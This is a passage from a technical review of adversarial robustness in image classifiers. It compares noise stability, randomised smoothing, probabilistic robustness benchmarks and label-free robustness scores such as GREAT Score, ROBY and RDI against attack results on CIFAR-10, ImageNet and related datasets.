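To test whether real networks behave this way, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. They did the same with Fashion MNIST, which has ten classes of small clothing images, and with some classes from a German traffic sign dataset. They attacked each correctly classified image by moving it along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 distances up to 5 and keeping the shortest that changed the predicted class. They then added 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that distance. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19.

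The table gives their results on test images. For the three smaller datasets, each figure is a median over several pairs of classes. The last three columns count only images that were open to attack.

| Data | Open to attack | Changed by noise at 2 times the attack's length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
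| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

An image counts as changed if even one of the 2,000 random perturbations alters its class, so these figures greatly overstate how often a single random perturbation does so. At ten times the attack's length, 83 perturbations changed the class of one cat image, and 4 changed the class of an aeroplane image. Noise stability would be 95.85% for the cat and 99.8% for the aeroplane, though an attacker could change either prediction with a perturbation a tenth as long.

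The 40.57% is nevertheless far too high for a flat boundary. If each image's distance to a flat boundary equaled the attack's length, 2,000 perturbations at ten times that length would change the prediction for at most 0.02% of the images. At five times that length, each perturbation would have a chance below 10⁻²⁷ of changing the prediction, so the 2.57% fits the formula even less well.

One reason is that the attack doesn't always find the nearest boundary point. It follows a single direction, so its length is only an upper limit on the true distance. For one pair of traffic signs, random perturbations at most as long as the attack changed the classification of 1.84% of the attackable test images, which would be impossible if the attack had always found the nearest boundary point. Even a modest overestimate of the distance has a large effect. If the true distance is 60% of the attack's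 length, noise ten times as long as the attack crosses a flat boundary about once in 2,300 draws, so 2,000 draws are more likely than not to include a crossing. For noise five times as long as the attack to cross equally often, the true distance would have to be about 30% of the attack's length.

Curvature may account for the rest. If the boundary bends around the input, noise can cross it in more directions and is therefore more likely to do so. The strongest noise also takes an image far outside the range of ordinary pictures. The cat's perturbations had a length of 19.4 and changed some values by more than 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a boundary that is flat near the original image may curve that far away. The experiments don't show how much of the excess comes from curvature and how much from imperfect attacks.

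Sutton and colleagues also added noise to the CIFAR-10 images during training, but this did not help. With the weakest noise, which shifted each value by up to 0.1, the median share of images open to attack rose from 90.0% to 95.3%. With shifts of up to 1, it rose to 97.1%, and median test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 84.0%. But in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that training with Gaussian noise removed most adversarial errors on a controlled visual task.

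### Estimating the distance from stronger noise

The exponential bound applies when the noise stays a fixed multiple of ε as the number of dimensions grows. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate behaves differently, because its typical length is σ√n. Its component towards a flat boundary has standard deviation σ whatever the dimension, so the noise crosses the boundary at a rate of

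Φ(−ε/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The crossing rate therefore reveals the distance: ε = −σΦ⁻¹(rate).

The next table applies this formula to 3,072 dimensions.

| Typical length of the noise, as a multiple of ε | Distance to the boundary, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance that one draw crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.1 | about 10⁻²⁸ |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1 in 67 million |
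| 24 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 55 | 1.0 | 16% |

Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times the attack's length, where it almost never crosses a flat boundary. At 24 times the attack's length, a few thousand draws are enough to measure the crossing rate well. An operator doesn't know ε in advance, but can raise σ until about 1% of the noisy copies change class. The claim that sampling takes exponentially many draws therefore holds for short noise but not for noise whose length grows with √n.

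Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already worked out how this factor depends on the shape of the boundary. They consider how far one must move in a random direction to change the class. For a flat boundary this distance is typically about √n times ε, and they prove that the same holds for a boundary with sufficiently low curvature. They define curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, from either side, at its most sharply bent point.

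They also consider an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The shortest successful perturbation has a length of about √(n/m) times ε, so an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. They tested this prediction on four networks, including two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

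This is good evidence that those networks' boundaries were fairly flat, but it does not settle what happens with completely random noise. The curvature condition becomes much stricter as the subspace shrinks. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem guarantees its result with 80% confidence only if the boundary's radius of curvature is at least 17 million times ε. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so noise may still behave as predicted when the boundary is more curved. Fawzi and colleagues supported the low-curvature assumption with two-dimensional slices of the input space, in which the boundaries looked almost straight except where several classes met.

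*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tests the Gaussian formula directly. Its example is a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The formula puts the boundary at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. On CIFAR-10, noise of this strength has a typical length of 5.54, so 99% accuracy in noise implies that a linear classifier is vulnerable to an adversarial perturbation more than 20 times smaller than the typical noise.

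For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network made 1% errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a PGD attack could find, up to a limit of 1. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained with and without added noise, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its errors were farther away than the formula implied. Ford and colleagues counted errors against the correct label, which for correctly classified images is the same as counting changes of prediction.

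The formula can fail badly on a single image. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, so the formula predicts a distance of about 0.246 to that class. An attack aimed at the same class found an example at 0.189, in reasonable agreement with the prediction. But an attack that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Noise that mostly crosses one part of the boundary gives little information about a closer part that it rarely reaches.

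The formula can underestimate or overestimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose that a network assigns an image's class to every point within 5.7 of the image and a different class to every point farther away. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 leaves this ball about 1% of the time, so the formula gives a distance of 0.23, although the true distance is 5.7. If instead the other class occupies only a thin spike whose tip is 0.01 from the image, noise almost never lands in the spike, and the formula overestimates the distance. An operator who trusts the formula is assuming that the boundary is roughly flat out to the distance that the noise travels.

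Ford and colleagues give another argument without this assumption. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a noisy copy lands in some region with probability μ below one half, the median distance from the noisy copies to that region is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Equality holds when the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network. In their experiments, five networks came close to this limit. However, the result applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image at their centre. In the example of the ball, the noisy copies lie very close to the boundary, while the clean image is 5.7 away.

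Stability under noise can also rank trained networks in the wrong order. Ford and colleagues examined a well-known adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network resists small l∞ perturbations, and earlier researchers had observed that it does so largely by thresholding each pixel to black or white. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. Under noise that turned random pixels black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. An operator who chose the network that was more stable under noise would probably have chosen the one that is easier to attack.

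Noise was more useful for exposing defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, such as compressing the image or randomly resizing it, which later attacks had defeated. These defences mask gradients, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring this accuracy requires no gradients, so masking them cannot improve the result. The MNIST network shows that a genuine defence can also fail this test, so a defence that fails needs to be tested with a better attack before it is judged ineffective.

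### What randomised smoothing certifies

Noise can also provide a certificate, but the certificate belongs to a different classifier. Randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a certificate in 2019, replaces the original classifier with a vote. To classify an image, it adds Gaussian noise many times, runs the original classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common class. Let p be the probability that the original classifier returns this class on a noisy copy, and suppose that p is greater than one half. Then the vote has the same winner for every image within an l2 distance of

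σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof uses no label and bounds how quickly p, the share of noisy copies assigned to the winning class, can fall as the image moves. Among classifiers that start with the same p, the share falls fastest for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a movement of length r, that classifier's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same starting p keeps at least as large a share.

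With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, the certified radius is 0.23, the same number that Ford and colleagues derive from a 1% error rate. This number is a lower limit for the vote whatever the shape of the boundary, but for the original classifier it is only an estimate of the distance to the boundary, correct if the boundary is flat. In the thin spike example, the original classifier has an adversarial example at distance 0.01, but too few noisy copies land in the spike to change the vote. An operator who measures p and then deploys the original classifier therefore has no guarantee.

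Because p is estimated from a finite number of draws, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, p could be slightly below 1. At 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that 10,000 draws can support is 3.2σ, and a million draws raise it only to about 4.35σ. A large radius therefore requires strong noise, and the original classifier has to recognise images despite it. Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks at the same noise level on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on single noisy copies was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. A vote over many copies can be more accurate than a single prediction, but it can't recover information that the noise has destroyed.

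Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind need exponentially many draws, because so few random perturbations change the class of even a very vulnerable image. The objection is sound for using noise to detect adversarial examples of the original classifier, but weaker against randomised smoothing, which does not need to find adversarial examples. If hardly any noisy copies change class, p is close to 1 and the vote has a larger certified radius. The main drawbacks of smoothing are that it needs thousands of forward passes per prediction and that the noise reduces accuracy.

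### Probabilistic robustness as a goal in itself

In some applications, the chance that ordinary disturbances cause an error matters more than whether an attacker could cause one. A factory camera, for example, may face dust and sensor noise but no adversary. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction remains correct under random perturbations from a specified distribution. Its advocates argue that many applications need the risk of error to be below an acceptable level rather than zero. On a correctly classified input, probabilistic robustness equals noise stability.

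*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on seven datasets to see how training affects both kinds of robustness. The table shows some of its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the noise shifts each one by a random amount up to the stated limit. The two noise columns average over the test images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

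| Training | Accuracy | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network shows most clearly how much probabilistic and adversarial robustness can differ. Its probabilistic robustness to weak noise is 97.64%, but AutoAttack defeats it on every image. Training with noise raises probabilistic robustness, but AutoAttack still succeeds on every image. Adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness, and in most of the comparisons it improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. However, adversarial training here took ten times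 as long per pass through the data as ordinary training and lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 points.

Stability under weak noise does a poor job of distinguishing adversarially robust networks from vulnerable ones. At the 0.03 limit, a network trained with Laplace noise, which has more frequent large values than Gaussian noise, scored 99.45%, slightly above an adversarially trained network with 99.27%. The adversarially trained network had 48.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas noise-trained networks in the benchmark generally scored close to zero under strong attacks. The gap between the two groups was much clearer at the 0.12 limit, where the noise-trained networks scored between 68% and 85% and the adversarially trained ones between 93% and 95%. This agrees with the Gaussian formula, in which noise has to be strong before it gives any information about a nearby boundary.

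Within the more robust group, noise stability did not correctly rank the networks by adversarial robustness. The benchmark includes six versions of adversarial training and a hybrid that uses attacks to improve probabilistic robustness. At the 0.03 limit, 20 of the 21 pairs among these seven networks differ in probabilistic robustness, and in 18 of those 20 the network with the higher value had the lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The seven networks are close together, with AutoAttack accuracies between 44% and 49%, so a reversal on one dataset and one architecture may not hold elsewhere. It is still a reason not to use small differences in noise stability to choose between networks that are already fairly robust.

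Whether adversarial training helps also depends on which disturbances the operator expects. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped against uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, which all change pixels independently. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, Ford and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Other changes to training can move average-case and worst-case robustness in opposite directions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, added a loss term that rewards or penalises class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others. When they penalised selectivity in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, average accuracy on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions rose from 13.5% to 17%. The same change made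 the network more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, while rewarding selectivity made it less vulnerable. Among networks that differ mainly in selectivity, better average-case stability would therefore indicate greater adversarial vulnerability.

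## Do the measures rank networks by adversarial robustness?

Whether a stability measure ranks networks correctly depends on the networks being compared. It can rank networks in reverse order when they differ mainly in class selectivity, while distinguishing an ordinary network from an adversarially trained one is often easy. A fair test needs many networks that differ in many ways. Kim and colleagues ran such a test on 1,344 networks. Two of their measures, output divergence and the local Lipschitz constant, need no labels. Both predicted robust accuracy better than chance, but each put between a quarter and a third of all pairs of networks in the wrong order.

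### A test with 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues varied eight choices that developers make when they train a robust network:

- the architecture (three options);
- ordinary training or one of three kinds of adversarial training;
- one or ten attack steps per training image;
- an ordinary optimiser or one that also perturbs the weights;
- the batch size (four options);
- whether to crop and flip the images;
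- whether to add extra data;
- whether to stop training early.

Every combination of settings would give 1,536 networks. Ordinary training uses no attack, so the number of attack steps does not apply to it. This reduces the total to 1,344 networks, including 192 with ordinary training.

Kim and colleagues then attacked each network with ten-step PGD, using an l∞ limit of 8/255. AutoAttack would have been stricter, but they estimated that it would take at least a year on six graphics processors. When they compared the two attacks on 30 published networks, the robust generalisation gap under PGD increased almost linearly with the gap under AutoAttack, with two exceptions.

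Like the attack, both label-free measures use PGD. They take ten steps to search near each image for the largest output divergence or the largest Lipschitz ratio. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The measures need no labels, but because they run a similar search, they take almost as much computation as the attack. They can also fail in the same way. If masked gradients stop PGD from finding the worst case, the measure and the attack's robustness estimate agree, but both are wrong.

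Kim and colleagues computed every measure on the training images. An operator would use new, unlabelled images, on which a network may be much less stable.

### Why smoother networks had larger gaps

The table gives Kendall's τ for six of the measures. Boundary thickness measures how much of the straight line from an image to an adversarial example lies where the original class leads only moderately. The path norm requires no images. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. The last column covers only networks with a fairly low loss on attacked training images, which excludes the non-robust ones.

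| Measure | Needs labels | τ with the robust generalisation gap | τ with robust accuracy on new data | τ with the gap, more robust networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output divergence | No | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | No | −0.23 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| Boundary thickness | No | −0.02 | 0.32 | −0.50 |
| Path norm | No | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Norm of the loss gradient | Yes | −0.42 | −0.17 | −0.63 |
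| Loss on attacked images | Yes | −0.78 | −0.58 | −0.76 |

A network with a larger output divergence or Lipschitz constant is less stable, so the negative correlations with the gap show that less stable networks tended to have smaller gaps. A smaller gap does not imply greater robustness. An ordinary network that misclassifies every image under PGD has a gap of zero, because its robust accuracy is zero on both the training data and new data. Some adversarially trained networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data and at most 65% on new data, a gap of at least 35 points. They were more stable on the training images and could still be far more robust than the ordinary network.

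As expected, less stable networks tended to have lower robust accuracy. Output divergence had a τ of −0.45 with robust accuracy, which means it put 72.5% of network pairs in the right order. The local Lipschitz constant had a τ of −0.40 and ordered 70% of pairs correctly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constant predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap. The path norm, by contrast, is clearly related to the gap but hardly at all to robust accuracy, so a good result for one target is little evidence of a good result for the other.

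Part of the correlation with the gap comes from how the gap is defined. One of its two terms is robust accuracy on the training data, and stability on the training images comes close to measuring that. The loss on attacked training images comes closer still, and it was among the best predictors of the gap. Kim and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that too much smoothness, or too large a margin, can harm robust generalisation, but a correlation with the gap can't establish that. Their better evidence is that robust accuracy on new data was high when the loss on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1, and not when it was lowest. This suggests overfitting, but computing that loss requires labels.

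Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues suggested in 2020 that local smoothness might harm robust generalisation in neural networks. Kim and colleagues object that this conclusion came from fewer than 20 networks and from Lipschitz constants measured only on test images. They saw no harm from smoothness itself in their own larger collection, where the correlation between the Lipschitz constant and the robust generalisation gap was practically zero among the more robust networks.

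### Simpson's paradox

A trend that holds within every group of a dataset can vanish or reverse in the dataset as a whole. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it is always a risk when comparing networks. The 18 ImageNet networks that Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* are an example. Across all 18, more accurate networks were easier to attack, and the size of the perturbations that attacks needed was almost a linear function of the logarithm of the error rate. But within three families of architecture, deeper networks, which were generally also more accurate, resisted l∞ perturbations slightly better.

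Measures computed from weights are especially prone to the paradox because their typical values depend on the architecture. For instance, the logarithm of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights) ran from about 50 to 100 in the smallest of Kim and colleagues' architectures and from about 140 to 200 in a larger one. Its τ with the gap was 0.18 over all networks but averaged 0.37 among networks with the same architecture. In a collection of published CIFAR-100 networks, the path norm's τ was 0.09 overall and averaged 0.55 within architectures.

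Earlier researchers studying ordinary generalisation dealt with such groups by changing one training choice at a time. They computed τ within each set of networks that differed only in, say, batch size, then averaged it over all such sets. Kim and colleagues found that τ varied widely between sets. When only the optimiser changed, the τ between output divergence and the gap averaged −0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.70.

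Some of this spread is unavoidable because the sets are tiny. There were only two options for the number of attack steps, so each set was a single pair of networks, for which τ can only be 1 or −1. The average τ for output divergence was −0.71, so about 85% of the pairs had a τ of −1, and values of 1 and −1 in that proportion always have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Batch size had four options, and sets of four networks would produce a standard deviation of 0.49 even for a measure with no relation to the gap. The observed figure was 0.46. The spread shows that a ranking of two or four networks is unreliable, but it is weak evidence about how a measure performs over hundreds.

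Kim and colleagues propose fixing one choice, such as the architecture, and computing τ over all the networks that share it. Fixing the architecture left the correlations for the two label-free measures almost unchanged. Fixing the number of attack steps used in training weakened the average correlation with the gap from −0.45 to −0.15 for output divergence and from −0.23 to −0.01 for the Lipschitz constant. Most of the apparent relation with the gap therefore came from comparing networks trained with different numbers of steps.

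The relevant correlation depends on the decision. A developer choosing a batch size needs the correlation with everything else held constant. An operator choosing among downloaded networks can seldom hold anything constant, so the correlation over all networks is more relevant, as long as the candidates resemble the mixture that Kim and colleagues trained.

### Telling robust networks from ordinary ones

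A measure could correlate moderately with robust accuracy merely by separating adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones. Suppose a measure placed all 192 ordinary networks below the 1,152 adversarially trained ones and ordered the networks within each group at random. About a quarter of all pairs contain a network from each group, so τ with robust accuracy would be about 0.25 if adversarial training always improved robustness. The observed values, ignoring the sign, are clearly higher, at 0.45 and 0.40. When all the networks compared had the same training method, the average τ was no weaker, at −0.47 for output divergence and −0.45 for the Lipschitz constant.

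The measures may still capture little more than whether adversarial training worked. Training with one attack step per image is fast but can make the network lose its robustness, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. If this had happened to all the one-step networks, four sevenths of the collection would have been non-robust, and a measure that only separated robust from non-robust networks would have had a τ of 0.49. It did not happen to all of them, but when two networks differed only in the number of steps, the one with the smaller output divergence was more robust in 97% of cases. Among networks with the same number of steps, output divergence had an average correlation of only −0.29 with robust accuracy, and the correlation varied widely between groups. The Lipschitz constant had a stronger correlation, at −0.40.

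Linear regressions by Kim and colleagues suggest that the label-free measures predict little once the non-robust networks are excluded. Each regression combined the loss on attacked training images with one other measure. Among the more robust networks, every combination explained at least 86% of the variation in the gap, but adding output divergence or the Lipschitz constant to the loss increased the share explained by at most about one percentage point. For robust accuracy on new data, the same kind of regression explained only 13% of the variation with output divergence, 16% with the Lipschitz constant and 20% with boundary thickness.

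*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) collected more than 80 published networks and evaluated each with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that needs no gradients. Each attack tries only the images that survived the earlier ones. Among networks with the same architecture, those trained ordinarily were significantly less smooth than those trained for robustness. An operator cannot use this result to tell which of two robust networks is better, or to compare networks with different architectures.

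Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis on more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, again with the gap as the target. They single out the probability margin, the loss and the norm of the loss gradient as reliable across the three datasets, but all three measures need labels. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence, such as networks with zero gradients and networks that make random choices, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they aren't robust. An operator judging an unfamiliar defence therefore can't assume that these results apply to it.

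### Scores that avoid attacks

Output divergence and the local Lipschitz constant take about as much computation as an attack, so several researchers have looked for faster measures. An early candidate was CLEVER, which uses sampled gradients. Su and colleagues included it in their comparison of 18 networks, but it took so much computation that they applied it to 100 images instead of the 1,000 they used for their attacks.

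They also ran into the problem that logit scales differ between networks. One of their attacks can be set to continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen logit gap. With a gap of 40, it almost never succeeded against one small network, although that network was among the easiest to fool when measured by perturbation size.

Three later scores need neither attacks nor gradients. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) averages a network's probability margin over artificial images. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) measure how well a network separates the classes in its last layers. Spearman's correlation, used in the table, is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. Like Kendall's τ, it runs from −1 to 1, but it is usually further from zero.

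| Score | Label-free | Networks in the main test | Attacks | Agreement with the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score | No | 17 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet, all with some robustness | AutoAttack | Spearman 0.66 on CIFAR-10, or 0.90 after tuning; 0.8 on ImageNet |
| ROBY | Can be | 10 on each of three image datasets, all ordinary | PGD | Kendall 1 on every dataset |
| RDI | Yes | 6 or 7 on each of five image datasets and 5 for speech | PGD and three others; a separate attack for speech | Kendall 1 on every dataset |

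#### GREAT Score

The GREAT Score starts from the certificate that divides a margin by a bound on the slope. Such bounds are hard to compute, so Li and colleagues use one from the theory of smoothing. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, its average over standard Gaussian noise changes by at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for each unit by which the noise shifts. A generative model turns Gaussian noise into an image, and the classifier's probability margin on that image lies between 0 and 1 if errors count as zero. The average margin over many generated images therefore has a bounded slope. Li and colleagues divide this average by 0.80, or equivalently multiply it by √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, to get the score, which they present as a certified lower bound on the average distance to an adversarial example.

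The last step of the proof doesn't hold. The bound limits the effect of shifting z, the generator's input, but an attacker changes the image directly, and the proof doesn't limit how fast the classifier's output changes with the image. Even with such a limit, a positive average margin would not protect every image.

The linear classifier with weights 3 and 4 is a counterexample. At an input where its score is 1, the distance to the boundary is 0.2. The class probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the margin is 0.46 and the supposedly certified radius is 0.58, almost three times the true distance. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten raises the radius to 1.25 but does not move the boundary. If a generator produced only images close to this input, the GREAT Score would be far above their average distance to the boundary.

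In the experiments, the score stayed below the size of the perturbations that an attack found, both for 20 images on one network and on average for each of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks. But Li and colleagues chose only networks with some robust accuracy, whose decision boundaries should be relatively far from the images, so an ordinary network would be a harder test. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained against l∞ attacks are underconfident, while the ordinary network in their comparison was overconfident. A score that increases with the probability margin might therefore rank the ordinary network near the top.

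The score values that Li and colleagues list for the 17 networks have a Kendall's τ of 0.47 with RobustBench's robust accuracy, similar in size to what Kim and colleagues found for output divergence. Tuning raises τ to 0.74. To tune the score, Li and colleagues tried four output functions that turn logits into values between 0 and 1, each with an adjustable scale. They set each scale so that the ranking agreed as closely as possible with the perturbations from an attack on the same 17 networks. The resulting Spearman correlations with RobustBench were −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90, and they adopted the version with 0.90. Because the correlation depends so heavily on the output function, the score mostly measures how each network scales its logits. The tuned version also requires an attack, and because its scale was fitted to these 17 networks, the results don't show how it would rank others.

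The ImageNet result rests on five networks, and a random ordering of five items reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries. The robustness ranking itself also depends somewhat on which images are attacked. When Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the generated images, its ranking of the CIFAR-10 networks had a correlation of only 0.73 with RobustBench's ranking on real images, so no score computed from the generated images could be expected to match RobustBench perfectly.

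GREAT Score needs labels, but nobody has to assign them by hand. A generator produces an image of a given class, and the score uses that class as the correct answer. For their tests on commercial face-recognition services, Li and colleagues took the gender labels from another classifier. Knowing the class helps when predicting robust accuracy, because the score then reflects errors as well as stability. On real unlabelled images one would have to use the predicted class, and the score would then measure only confidence. GREAT Score needs only one forward pass per image, ran 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on most of the networks, and works on services that return only class probabilities.

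#### ROBY and RDI

ROBY and RDI treat a network's internal representations of images as clusters, one for each class. If the clusters are tight and far apart, each image should be far from the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues compute ROBY for each pair of classes by adding the two clusters' average spreads and subtracting the distance between their centres. A lower value should mean a more robust network. Their description doesn't specify whether images are grouped by true or predicted class, but the formula works with either.

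Song and colleagues use predicted classes explicitly. They compute the average distance of images from the centre of their own class, D_within, and the average distance of the class centres from the overall centre, D_between. The score is

RDI = (D_between − D_within) / the larger of the two,

and higher values should mean more robustness. With D_between = 10 and D_within = 4, RDI is 0.6. Multiplying the whole representation by ten changes nothing, so RDI avoids the problem of scale that affects the logit margin. But neither score checks whether distance in the representation tracks distance in the input, so a network with tight, distant clusters may still be easy to attack.

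In the reported results, the network with the lower ROBY had the lower attack success rate in all 135 pairs of networks that share a dataset. One CIFAR-10 pair had success rates of 55.04% and 55.08%, a difference of four images in 10,000. It's hard to see how any indirect measure could be that precise.

ROBY's perfect record did not hold when other researchers, Song and colleagues, computed it for their own networks. Their published values can be compared with attack success.

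| Data | Networks | τ between ROBY and attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | −0.07 |
| Fashion MNIST | 6 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7 | 0.62 |
| Speech commands | 5 | −0.40 |

ROBY did no better than chance on the three datasets that Chen and colleagues had used. Song and colleagues were promoting a rival score and may have implemented ROBY differently, but their explanation is plausible. ROBY rescales its distances separately within each network, so values from different networks are not comparable.

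RDI correctly ordered all 91 pairs of Song and colleagues' networks. ROBY also had a perfect record on its developers' networks, so RDI's result needs an independent test before anyone relies on it. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy puts the six networks in the same order as RDI does. Song and colleagues count every error on the attacked images as a successful attack, apparently including images the network already got wrong, so their measure of attack success partly reflects accuracy. But accuracy does not explain the perfect rankings on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it orders the networks quite differently.

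Both tests also depend on weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed PGD to change each value by 0.1 but gave it only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could change each value by at most 0.025. It succeeded on 73% to 91% of the images. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark to 0%. If a stronger attack defeated all the ordinary networks on nearly every image, they would barely differ in robustness, and RDI would have predicted which networks were harder for a particular weak attack. Croce and colleagues give an example of a weak attack overstating robustness. One defence's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and a random search with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.4%.

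Adversarial training provides a simpler check because it makes a large difference to robustness, which any useful score should reflect. Song and colleagues found that RDI rose in almost every case when they trained the same architecture adversarially. ROBY improved for 29 of Chen and colleagues' 30 networks, but usually by very little. On CIFAR-10 the median improvement was about 0.01, while the ordinary networks' scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. Lower ROBY scores indicate more robustness, so an operator using ROBY would have chosen an ordinary ResNet101, which scored 0.21, over an adversarially trained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network that scored 0.60.

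## Do the measures predict accuracy on new data?

Among image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly, the more stable networks often generalise better, so a stability measure may help an operator without labels predict ordinary mistakes. The relation is much less dependable than the best-known correlations suggest, and it varies with which networks are compared and whether the measure is used to predict the loss or the number of errors. It also doesn't extend to the robust generalisation gap, which was larger for the more stable networks in Kim and colleagues' collection.

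### What the theory assumes

The usual theoretical argument comes from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. Before looking at any training data, divide the space of all labelled examples into K regions. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the loss on any example differs by at most ε from the loss on every training example in the same region. Suppose that the n training examples are independent draws from the distribution that also supplies the new data, and that the loss never exceeds M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new data differs from the training loss by at most

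ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The first term limits how much the loss can vary within a region, and the second limits how much the share of training examples in each region can differ from that region's true probability.

Input margins fit this definition. If every training example is at least γ from the decision boundary, we can divide the input space into regions no wider than γ and split each region by label. A new example in the same region as a training example then gets the same prediction and has the same label, so ε is zero. If some training examples lack the margin, the bound on the error rate grows by their share of the training set.

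K, the number of regions, is probably too large for the bound to be useful on CIFAR-10. With 50,000 training images, the second term is below 1 only if K is below about 36,000, or 3,600 per class. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are mostly more than 4.5 apart, and images of the same class are probably not much closer. Regions about 2 wide would then seldom contain two training images, so K would exceed n and the bound would be above 100%.

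The theorem also bounds the generalisation gap, not accuracy. A classifier that assigns every image to the same class has a constant loss for each label, so it is robust with K = 10 and ε = 0. With 50,000 images and 99% confidence, the bound on its gap is 2.1 percentage points. The bound holds, because the classifier's accuracy is about 10% on both the training data and new data.

Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", meaning that, as the samples grow, the average loss on almost every new sample is not appreciably higher than the training loss. This condition is close to a definition of generalising and doesn't require stability under small changes to an input, so the theorem doesn't imply that such stability is necessary for learning. It is consistent with the fact that ordinary networks can classify new images well and still fail under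 tiny perturbations.

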